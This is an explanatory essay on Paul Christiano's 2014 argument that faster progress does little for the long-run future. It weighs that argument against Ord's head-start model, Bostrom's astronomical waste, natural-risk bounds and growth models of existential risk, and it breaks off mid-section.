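# Paul Christiano's "On Progress and Prosperity": Does Faster Growth Help the Long-Run Future?

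## What does the essay argue, and what was it answering?

In *On progress and prosperity*, posted on 15 October 2014 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, Paul Christiano argues that faster progress does a great deal for people of the next few centuries but rather little for everyone who comes after them. He is responding to the many people who conclude from the benefits of past progress that further progress will be very valuable too. He accepts that technological, economic and social progress have made human life much better over the past few centuries and have made societies better at coping with trouble, but he disputes that conclusion.

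Christiano was then a doctoral student in learning theory (the mathematics of how machines learn from data) at the University of California, Berkeley. He later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, and by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on aligning machine-learning systems with human interests.

His argument depends on the distinction between a general speed-up and differential progress. A general speed-up makes every kind of progress happen earlier by the same amount and changes nothing else. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, describes it as moving "the entire internal clock of civilisation forward a year". Differential progress advances some kinds of knowledge or technology relative to others, usually favouring those that reduce danger over those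 that create it. For example, a general speed-up might bring vaccines, gene synthesis and everything else ten years early, while differential progress might bring only the vaccines early.

Humanity might eventually reach a plateau or suffer an existential catastrophe. At the plateau, further progress adds almost nothing to quality of life; Christiano calls such a world "saturated". An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what the future could hold. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts among the possible causes, and stresses that there is no chance to recover afterwards.

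### From a correlation to a mechanism

The common argument is that progress and welfare have risen together, so more progress will bring more welfare. Christiano accepts this kind of reasoning in general, but he objects that in this case people know why the two rose together, and once they know why, the correlation is no further evidence about new cases. (Technically, the explanation "screens off" the correlation.) Suppose a farmer has seen extra water bring a bigger crop every year for thirty years. If the farmer then learns that the water helped because the soil was dry, those thirty years are no reason to water a soaked field.

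In the past, better technology has made life better at the time and has also led to further improvements in technology a little later. Christiano thinks the historical record strongly supports both claims, and that much the same is true of economic progress and arguably of social progress.

The link from today's technology to tomorrow's has to give out eventually, though. Suppose progress runs into limits. A society that started a century ahead then arrives at the same final state as it would have reached anyway, and from that point on its people live no better for the head start. In symbols, let q(t) be the quality of life in year t. A general speed-up of s years puts q(t + s) in its place, so the gain in any given year is q(t + s) − q(t). While the curve is climbing, that difference can be large. On the plateau it is close to zero, and it stays there for as long as the plateau lasts. (What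 it is worth to reach the plateau sooner, and perhaps with more of the universe's resources still in reach, is a separate question.)

### How long can growth last?

The argument therefore depends on growth reaching a plateau early in the time that humanity might have. Christiano supports this with arithmetic. An economy that grows by 2% a year multiplies its output by 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, in 10,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Limits to growth* (2009), which Christiano evidently had in mind, puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at about 10^70. Each atom would then have to support about 10^16 economies the size of today's world economy. That figure is too low, because nobody could get further than 10,000 light-years from Earth in that time. The region within that distance holds perhaps 10^67 atoms, so each would have to support about 10^19 world economies.

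Christiano, crediting Hanson, writes that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would need to be about 10^140 times as valuable as modern society. (The online text prints this as "10140", without the superscript.) Hanson's number comes from a different scenario. In the passage that Vinding (2017) quotes at length in *The future of growth*, Hanson assumed that the world economy keeps doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years. That makes about 667 doublings, or growth by a factor of 10^200. Divided among 10^70 atoms, it comes to 10^130 of today's economies per atom. Today's economy supports roughly 10^10 people, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Hanson's 10^140 is therefore a number of people, but Christiano presents it as a multiple of the value of modern society.

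Christiano's own assumptions, that growth continues at 1% of the current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, imply a far larger increase in output. The sun has about five billion years left, and 1% of that is fifty million years. If the world economy grows at 3% a year, 1% of the current rate is 0.03%. Compounding 0.03% a year for fifty million years multiplies output by about 10^6,500.

| Assumption | Output multiplies by | Today's world economies per atom in the galaxy |
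|---|---|---|
| 2% a year for 10,000 years | 10^86 | 10^16 |
| Doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years (Hanson) | 10^200 | 10^130 |
| 0.03% a year for 50 million years (Christiano's stated assumptions) | about 10^6,500 | about 10^6,400 |

Correcting the slip makes the case stronger. At 0.03% growth a year, the economy doubles only about once every 2,300 years, but it would still reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 540,000 years, roughly 0.01% of the time the sun has left.

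Growth in particular physical quantities has to stop much sooner. Vinding reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year. At that rate people would need the sun's entire output within 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Vinding grants that these figures rest on present-day physics, and earlier predictions of limits to growth have failed because people found ways around the limits. But those predictions were mostly about food and raw materials, whose limits were much less certain than the speed of light.

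Limits on atoms and energy are not quite limits on welfare, as the economist Bryan Caplan argued against Hanson at Econlib (2009). Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual-reality machine, inside which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson added a reply to his post, saying that virtual experience may be enjoyable but is unlikely to be worth anything like that much to people. Christiano's argument does not depend on who is right. Caplan's lone inhabitant already has everything, so no later invention can improve that life, and a world in which no later invention can improve anyone's life is on a plateau, though a very high one. Welfare that kept rising without end on a fixed stock of matter would damage the argument, but Caplan's example does not show that this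 is possible.

### Problems that arrive with progress

If progress eventually plateaus, its speed makes no difference to how good life ultimately gets, but it might still affect the chance of reaching that plateau. Humanity may face dangers that threaten its whole future, and a more developed society may be better able to survive them. Christiano considers this objection and replies that people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Natural threats such as asteroids, disease and the burning out of the stars also exist, but they act slowly compared with human activity, and the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity in any given year is very small.

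In 2014, Christiano thought people could barely ruin the future even if they tried, except perhaps through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war. He expected most of the danger to come from things that technology had not yet made possible. Faster progress would bring better tools for handling those dangers, but it would also bring the dangers forward "at almost the same rate".

Christiano illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the world of 1900 magically replaces the world of 1800. People living between 1800 and 1900 would have far more pleasant lives. In the long run, the same inventions and the same dangerous moments would all arrive a hundred years sooner, and societies would be equally well equipped to face those dangers.

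Suppose civilisation passes through a series of stages of development, with a chance p_i of destroying itself at stage i. Its chance of surviving them all is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) and so on. A general speed-up only shortens the time between stages, so it leaves this product unchanged, whereas differential progress can lower one of the p's. The argument depends on how closely problems keep pace with remedies, which Christiano doesn't measure. If the dangers also depend on elapsed time, or if haste itself changes the p's, then a general speed-up could raise or lower the chance of survival. Economists have since modelled these possibilities.

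If progress instead stopped at a fixed date, such as 2100, and the level humanity had reached by then determined the entire future, every year of head start would matter a great deal. Christiano says that this "seems to strain plausibility", because almost all the ways progress could stop depend on what people do rather than on the date. A technology or conflict that halted progress would come earlier in a faster world, at much the same level of development.

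The rejoinder about momentum is that faster progress might lead to more progress and a better-functioning society, which might handle each problem better when it comes. Christiano responds by separating the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly. Wealth surely helps a society deal with a dangerous technology, but a society at a given level of development has the same wealth whether it took fifty years to get there or two hundred. Only the effects of the growth rate itself can make a difference, and he regards the evidence on those as treacherous. He grants that there is some evidence that faster progress makes people nicer, and that nicer people would help. He also notes that technology has advanced more or less continuously for about a thousand years with no apparent risk of stalling permanently, so it is hard to see what danger extra momentum would avert.

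The essay also gives a more general answer. Anyone who suggests that faster progress might help us handle some future danger is no longer extrapolating from the past. Science has cured diseases and made people richer, but that is no evidence about whether speed would help with such a danger, so the claim needs its own support, probably including a careful historical counterfactual. This is a fair objection to the common argument as people usually make it. It does not show that the possibilities are unreal, and Christiano's own view of where the dangers will come from needs the same kind of support.

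### What matters more, and what he concedes

If people create most of their own problems, the important comparison is between how fast they become able to create problems and how fast they become able to solve them. Christiano expects this ratio to matter much more than the overall pace of progress. In a parenthesis near the start, he says he considers differential intellectual progress "an order of magnitude more important" than absolute intellectual progress. He gives no calculation for this estimate, and it covers only intellectual progress, so it is best taken as a considered guess.

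Christiano is also deliberately vague about which changes are good. Some technologies might create value while others destroy it. Or technology might be good and the accumulation of wealth bad, if it were safer to be as poor as possible at any given level of technology. The record of improving lives cannot settle this, because it shows only the combined effect of everything that happened. Christiano remarks that he could have made the same argument in 1500, that it is not about artificial intelligence or any other particular scenario, and that nothing since 1500 seems to discredit it. That is true, but events since then do not confirm it either, because by his own account his prediction and the common one differ only after technology stops improving the quality of life.

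Christiano makes large concessions early in the essay. His case depends on counting the welfare of each future person as nearly equal to that of a person alive now, so that the far future outweighs the present because it has many more people. For someone who cares about the next 100 years, "and perhaps even the next 500 years", he thinks the common argument is accurate and should dominate. He also says that society badly underestimates how much good economic and technological progress does over that span. Slowing growth would hurt people alive today and especially their children and grandchildren, and he is uncomfortable with doing that for the sake of a utilitarian calculation. He calls the disagreement "painful", partly because a sensible listener will assume that he has made the usual mistakes of people who oppose progress.

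Christiano also hesitates because the view was unpopular. It was common on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and the risks of advanced AI, but unusual nearly everywhere else he went, among academics, philanthropists and Bay Area engineers. He says that ideas with that pattern of support generally deserve significant scepticism, though he thinks this one is "unusually solid".

### Where the argument came from

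Christiano had been working on the question for more than a year. In *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), a post on his blog Rational Altruist, he had argued that faster progress changes how soon people reach their destination but doesn't change the destination. The post puzzled some readers, and one thought it assumed its conclusion. In reply, he proposed splitting any action into a part parallel to progress and a part at right angles to it, and said the second part would typically have a much larger effect.

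A companion post of 7 May, *The value of prosperity* (2013), considers what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. People with more money speed up whatever they are paying for. They are not paying for wars, industrial accidents or natural disasters, so the result depends on whether those speed up as well. The next month, in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) (FAI is "friendly" AI, whose goals suit humanity), Christiano argued that growth does not speed up wars one for one, so a faster-growing world would go through fewer of them before it reached any given technological milestone. This argument that growth helps in the long run fits awkwardly with the tale of 1800 and 1900, where all the same things happen. The 2014 essay leaves room for it by allowing progress "a modest positive effect on long-term welfare",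 far smaller than its effects over the next few generations.

For a fuller version of his story, Christiano refers readers to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose Rutgers doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), appeared the same May. Beckstead sorts the good an action can do into three main types, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Speeding up development* describes. Proximate benefits are fairly short-run and predictable, such as curing a child's blindness. Speeding up development moves the world further along its existing path. A trajectory change alters that path, for example by reducing existential risk. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, the interviewer summarized the argument that actions which change the trajectory can be worth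 vastly more, in expectation, than actions with merely proximate benefits, then questioned Beckstead about its assumptions. Christiano in effect argues that speeding up development, the middle type, also does far less good over the very long run than changing the trajectory.

Christiano names Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as his opponent. Karnofsky had written about the general good that progress does, and Christiano says he agrees with many of the points. The two had already debated related questions on 19 August 2013, when they joined Beckstead, Carl Shulman and Robert Wiblin on a recorded call about "flow-through effects", the later and indirect consequences of helping people now. Jeff Kaufman published a transcript as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Christiano opened the call by saying that people understood very little about the long-run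 effects of poverty relief, economic development or faster technological progress, and that studying them deserved far more effort than it was getting.

Karnofsky agreed that the questions were very important but doubted that research would get far with them. He could not imagine trusting a back-of-the-envelope calculation about the world thousands of years from now enough to drop a promising cause because of it. He also argued from history that many of the people who had done most for humanity's distant prospects seemed simply to have been trying to be helpful, or even to help themselves. They had done something new extremely well, with results nobody had foreseen.

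Christiano's 2014 essay can answer the argument from history. Those results did good by increasing what people could do, even if nobody foresaw them, and on Christiano's account that way of doing good ends at the plateau. The essay has a much weaker answer to the other doubt, which was whether anyone could identify, reliably enough to act on it, which causes improve the long-run future.

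## How much is a one-year head start worth in the long run?

According to Christiano's plateau argument, a general speed-up does almost nothing for people who live after progress has leveled off. But its total value is the sum of its effects over the whole future, and that sum depends on how the future ends.

Let v(t) be the value of everything that happens to people in year t. It rises with quality of life and, on many moral views, with the number of people. If humanity's future ends in year T, its total value is the area under the curve of v from today to T. A one-year head start shifts the curve one year to the left, so the world gets v(t + 1) in year t. Ord uses this model in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he calls such a shift an "advancement". Suppose for now that the shift leaves each stage of development as dangerous as before, so the chance of a human-made catastrophe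 stays the same.

### Two kinds of ending

An external end comes on a calendar date that progress does not move, for instance when the sun burns out. An internal end is one that progress itself brings on, so a world that is a year ahead also ends a year sooner. Here is a civilisation that lasts six years and reaches a plateau in the fourth:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
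|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Head start, external end | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Head start, internal end | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | none | 21 |

With an external end, the civilisation skips a year worth 1 and gets an extra year worth 5, so it gains 4. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (working paper, September 2019), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give a general formula in which the benefit of advancing progress by one period is the length of the period times the difference in value between the last period and the first. For a one-year head start, that is roughly v(T) − v(0).

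How much this comes to depends on how high the curve goes. If the population and people's capacity for wellbeing stay about as they are, Greaves and MacAskill expect wellbeing to level off within a few thousand years, and the gain is modest. But suppose that people settle 0.01% of the solar systems in the Milky Way, with ten billion people in each, and live ten times as well as people do now. That makes 10^17 people, and Greaves and MacAskill reckon that one extra year of such a civilisation is worth more than 100,000 times the whole lives of everyone alive today. (On their assumptions the figure is actually above a million.)

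If humanity's end is internal, meaning that advancing progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year, the same head start loses 1 unit of value. This is the main result of Ord's 2024 essay for Forethought, though Greaves and MacAskill had put it in a footnote five years earlier. They wrote that such an advance in 2029 simply sacrifices the value that 2029 would have contained.

The loss doesn't depend on how good the future gets. In the table, the head start improves years 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 2 and 1, and makes no difference to years 4 and 5. Those gains add up to 4, which is the rise in value from 1 to 5. But the civilisation also loses year 6, which was worth 5. A higher plateau would increase the gains, but it would increase the value of the lost final year by the same amount, so the net loss always equals the value of the first year. Ord compares this to an album whose songs get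 steadily better. If you skip an early track, you reach the best ones sooner, but you hear the same music with one good song missing.

Ord allows two exceptions. First, skipping the present year is a gain if that year has negative value overall. Someone might believe this if they think that suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good in the world today. Second, a head start can be beneficial overall if it also avoids the danger of the skipped year, even though every later danger arrives sooner.

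One reader objected that no real policy lets the world skip levels of progress, and that people benefit from the levels in between. That's true, but it changes little. If the world makes eleven years' worth of progress in ten, people live through every level but spend one year less in total at levels close to today's, so they still lose about one year at present-day value.

Ord says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and he doesn't try to judge which kind of end is more likely. He counts asteroids and supervolcanoes as external, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and creeping bureaucracy as internal. If the chance of an external end is e, the two results combine to give an expected gain from a one-year head start of e × v(T) − v(0), which is positive whenever e is greater than v(0)/v(T). If the final year would be a thousand times as valuable as this one, any chance of an external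 end above one in a thousand makes the head start worth having. So under this model a head start does harm only if external ends are extremely unlikely or the future is not much better than the present. Even then, the harm is one year at today's level out of the whole future.

The analysis so far uses a zero discount rate, meaning that it counts a good year as equally good whenever it happens. One commenter's first reaction in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, on the Progress Forum, was that the result seemed to assume this. At a discount rate of 1% a year, and with constant wellbeing, the next 100 years contain 63% of all the value in an infinite future. A final year thousands of years away then counts for almost nothing, so a head start can have positive value even with an internal end, as long as life is improving fast enough. Ord anticipated this objection and answers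 that the case for progress would then rest on impatience, and would justify taking from the last people to live only because society had decided not to care much about them. Greaves and MacAskill say they know of no moral philosophers, and few theoretical economists, who would defend discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later.

### What follows from a plateau

A reader of Ord's 2024 essay pointed him to Christiano's essay from ten years earlier. Ord replied that he didn't recall reading it, and that its main argument was somewhat different from his own. He wrote that if progress levels off, reducing existential risk or otherwise changing humanity's trajectory is even more important than progress, but it doesn't follow that progress is as likely to be harmful as helpful. To reach that conclusion, one has to consider that the trajectory will end and that progress might affect when.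 Ord also thought it was not obvious that humanity would reach a plateau, mainly because it might not survive that long.

Ord is right about the logic, and Christiano had not claimed otherwise. But Ord's model does add to Christiano's account, because even if a head start is worth almost nothing in any given year on the plateau, the gains made on the way there can add up to the value of a whole year on it. If civilization has settled billions of worlds by then, that is a very large amount of value.

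A one-year head start is still worth a small part of the total. If the plateau lasts for nearly all of the future, the whole future is worth about v(T) × T, and one extra year at the top is worth about 1/T of that. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the later version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios that last from a million years, for a civilisation that stays on Earth, to ten trillion years, for one that spreads across the Milky Way. In those scenarios, an extra year adds between one part in a million and one part in ten trillion. Lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe instead raises the chance of getting the entire future, so a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the dangers of our own time is worth about a millionth of the future, however long it lasts.

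In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues that if humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, a one-year head start is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. He suggests that moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive, working for a year. Even an unusually good opportunity would probably advance it by only days.

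If progress eventually reaches a plateau, permanently speeding it up has much the same effect as a one-off head start. If value climbed steadily from near zero for 10,000 years and then stayed level until an external end, 1% faster progress would bring the plateau forward by about 100 years. The total gain would be worth about 50 years at the plateau level, whether the plateau lasted a million years or a billion. Ord adds that many apparent accelerations would have happened anyway. Agriculture, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably gave humanity only a head start.

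### Starlight going to waste

Delay also wastes energy, because stars are burning now with nobody using their output, and they will keep burning down at the same rate whatever people do. At first this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the size of the loss in 2003, in an argument about what he called astronomical waste.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could instead use the stars' energy to run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then seem to do more good than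 almost anything else.

But Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that people could realistically affect last for years or decades, so whether humanity ever settles the stars matters more than when. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This holds if the goal is to have as many good lives as possible. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, has more reason to hurry, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom thought such a person would have to weigh speed against safety.

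Christiano's (2013) post *Astronomical waste*, which shares its name with Bostrom's argument, approaches the same question using the age of the universe instead of a count of stars. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so if natural processes were destroying much more than one part in ten billion of its accessible value each year, we would be living at a very unusual moment in its history. Before looking at the details, then, we should expect the annual loss to be at most about one part in ten billion. The known rates at which stars burn out and galaxies drift out of reach seem to fit this estimate.

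The shifted curve also gives one part in ten billion for a plateau that lasts ten billion years, since 1/T is then 10^-10. At Christiano's rate, ten years of delay would lose about a billionth of what humanity could attain. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. Bostrom's figures imply a rate up to ten times higher than Christiano's, but even if the rate were a thousand times higher, the risk would still matter a thousand times more than the delay.

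### Asteroids and aliens

The most persistent critic in the comments under Christiano's 2014 essay had a better argument for faster progress. Christiano had dismissed the idea that an event at a fixed date might determine the whole future, but the critic found it entirely plausible. The critic argued that the timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes and visits from intelligent aliens doesn't depend on how fast we progress, and that a more advanced civilisation is more likely to survive them. Such events are rare, but one is bound to happen eventually.

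Christiano replied that he put the combined risk from all of these at less than 0.01% a year, with aliens contributing much less than the rest. It would be a remarkable coincidence if aliens first turned up in any particular ten thousand years out of the hundreds of millions or billions available. The critic answered that 0.01% a year was not small, because it adds up to a chance of nearly 10% over a thousand years of further progress.

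Christiano argued that the value of a one-year head start doesn't depend on how long humanity takes to become safe from external threats. Suppose these threats carry a risk r each year until humanity is advanced enough to protect itself. A one-year head start brings that day forward by a year, which raises the chance of survival by about r, whether protection would have taken a thousand years or ten thousand to develop. Christiano described a year of progress as equivalent to pausing all the natural threats for a year. The critic basically agreed, and maintained only that a risk of this size was still significant and that people had better methods for dealing with external threats than with human-made ones.

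Reducing natural extinction risk is a different benefit from the extra year at the top, and potentially a far larger one, because it raises the chance of having the whole future. In his 2024 essay, Ord calls the idea intriguing but doubts that the benefit is large, because there is so little natural extinction risk for progress to remove.

Christiano also argued that anyone worried about natural disasters should work on them directly. On the critic's model, cutting the risk from natural disasters by 1% over the next year does about as much good as making all progress 1% faster for that year. The world spends vastly more on progress than on preparing for asteroids and supervolcanoes, so it would be surprising if speeding up progress were the cheaper way to get that benefit. Another commenter added that an external threat is a reason to speed up progress mainly if it arrives while growth is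 still exponential. If the chance of coping rises with the logarithm of a society's resources, a year's head start helps much less once growth has slowed.

Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk is well below Christiano's 0.01%. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives limits on the risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives an upper bound of one in 870,000 a year.

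The method covers unknown natural threats, as long as they are no more common now than in the past. It seems to cover hostile aliens too, unless human activity attracts them. Our survival could bias the calculation, since only a species that survived can do it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias, and in their simplest version it changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if a species needs a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, before it can study its own past, which they consider implausible.

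### Safety measured in years of progress

The table uses these estimates to compare speed and safety. It gives the head start that would do as much good for the long-run future as cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

| What makes a head start valuable | Value of one year, as a share of the future | Head start equal to a 0.1-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| External risk at Christiano's ceiling of 0.01% a year | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
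| External risk at the most cautious bound for *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 14,000 | 14 years |
| External risk at the one-in-ten bound for *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 87 years |
| External risk at the one-in-ten bound for the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 870 years |
| Lost cosmic resources only | 1 in 10 billion | 10 million years |

The four figures for external risk use upper limits, so if the true risk is lower, the head start would have to be longer. Even ten years of extra progress for the whole world would be an enormous achievement, and 870 years is longer than the time since the Black Death.

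The comparison assumes that an existential catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future, that future people count as much as present ones, and that the head start lasts until humanity can protect itself from external threats. The bounds from the fossil record cover only extinction, and the risk of a natural disaster that left survivors but permanently ruined civilisation would add to the value of speed. The table also assumes that humanity's chances are otherwise good. If the chance of surviving everything else were only 50%, a 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth twice as large a share of the expected future, and every head start in the last column would double. The table leaves out what a 0.1-point cut would cost and whether anyone knows how to achieve one.

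The most important assumption is that a head start leaves human-made danger unchanged. Natural risk is only one in 870,000 a year. If moving a year ahead changed the chance of a human-made catastrophe by just one in 100,000, in either direction, that effect would be almost nine times as large as the protection from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks.

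## Can faster growth change the chance of catastrophe?

Christiano's claim that faster progress brings dangers and remedies forward at almost the same rate is true of only some dangers. Faster progress doesn't change the danger of inventing something, which is the same whether the invention comes early or late. But it reduces a danger that recurs every year people live with a technology, because the world moves past that technology sooner.

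### Danger per year and danger per step

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, for example while countries keep nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as running an experiment nobody has run before, and doesn't depend on how long the world waits before taking it. In the model of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), slowing down adds months of exposure to state risk but doesn't change the risk of each step.

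Suppose a stage of development has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and lasts 100 years. The chance of a catastrophe during that stage is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the world gets through the same stage in 50 years, the chance is 4.9%. Now suppose instead that the stage contains five inventions, each with a 2% chance of ending civilisation. The chance is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, whether the inventions take a century or a decade.

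The five inventions are an example of the case Christiano describes in his story of 1800 and 1900. But he treated war as a state risk when he remarked in 2013 that a faster-growing world goes through fewer wars before each milestone.

*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold (2019), presented an early economic model of the problem, which one commenter compared to getting home in the rain. Someone who runs gets less wet than someone who walks, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, both would hit the same number.

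The commenter suspected that if growth stopped, the hazard rate would drop sharply, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised Aschenbrenner's work, disagreed. Trammell guessed that most of the present hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the hazard today were 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. This guess covers only today's hazard. Trammell also pointed out that Ord's much higher estimate for this century, nearly 20%, comes mostly from technologies Ord expects later in the century. Nobody knows whether the danger from those technologies will come from developing them or from their continued existence.

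### Why a balanced speed-up cannot raise state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the case of state risk in general. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The cumulative hazard X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of never having a human-made catastrophe is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once, the sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

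X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second integral divides the hazard rate at each level by the speed at which the world passes through that level. Going faster through any range of levels reduces that range's contribution to the total without changing the contribution of any other range.

For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for 100 years, then 0.3% a year for another 100, and then zero. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of catastrophe. At double speed each period lasts 50 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance is 18%. But in year 75 the hazard is 0.3% in the faster world and 0.1% in the slower one. People living then could fairly object that growth had tripled their risk that year, even though it had nearly halved the overall risk.

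If the hazard doesn't fall towards zero quickly enough, X is infinite and a catastrophe will eventually happen, with or without a temporary speed-up. So in this model a balanced acceleration either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. The worst policy is to stop, because the world then faces its current hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

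This result depends on two major conditions. Everything that affects the hazard has to speed up together, and faster growth helps only if the world eventually becomes safe, which the integral gives no reason to expect.

### Can wealth buy safety?

Faster growth could change the chance of catastrophe if existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it might. Economists use this term for a pattern seen in some countries, where pollution rose as they industrialised and fell once they were rich enough to care more about clean air than about a little extra income.

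In their model, a planner decides each year how much possible consumption to give up for safety, either by banning risky production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard falls.

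Whether the risk of catastrophe falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is above 1. In this model, civilisation has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies in support of a value above 1.

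Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so a head start of about a year and a half does as much good as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If speed protected people only from natural disasters, the same benefit could require a head start of 870 years.

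The size of this benefit depends almost entirely on the assumed hazard of 0.1% a year, which the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Trammell's illustrative hazard of 1% per century is a tenth as high, so skipping the next ten years of risk would be worth about a tenth as much.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had a more basic objection to Aschenbrenner's original version, which another commenter quoted under leopold's post in 2020. Shulman thought that the model was "assuming away approximately all of the problem" by treating safety policy as a choice that all of humanity makes together. If humanity did choose that way, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and the world would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. But even the largest countries contain only a small part of the world's population, and politicians care more about their own terms of office.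 Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the danger from a race to build very capable AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical factors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely concede this. They write that if policy is far from optimal, the benefit of acceleration could shrink or even reverse, and they call for research on how policy goes wrong. They add that growth is a weak argument against regulation, since one of the main ways it reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. But they maintain that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common. His objection removes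 much of the reason to expect the danger to end, though it doesn't affect the point about spending less time in danger.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the 2020 version among the best arguments that humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if people survive the next few centuries. But he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the risk. That suits climate change, but the people most worried about existential risk are thinking of AI and engineered diseases, where the danger comes from technology. He also doubts that moving workers and scientists into safety work will always make people safer. For example, research on deflecting asteroids could give someone the means to steer one towards Earth. Like Shulman, he doubts that governments will spend anything close to the right amount.

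Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model is robust to his criticism. It does answer his point about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly, but it leaves his third doubt unanswered. It answers the second only by assuming that people can always lower the hazard by holding their consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. They argue that if this were false, civilisation would be doomed however fast it grew. That is a good reason to ignore that possibility when choosing how fast to grow, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

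### When speed makes things worse

So far the hazard has depended on how advanced technology is, but it might also depend on how fast technology is advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the length of the stage. The table applies this to a stage that has a cumulative hazard of 0.1 at normal speed, with no change in safety policy.

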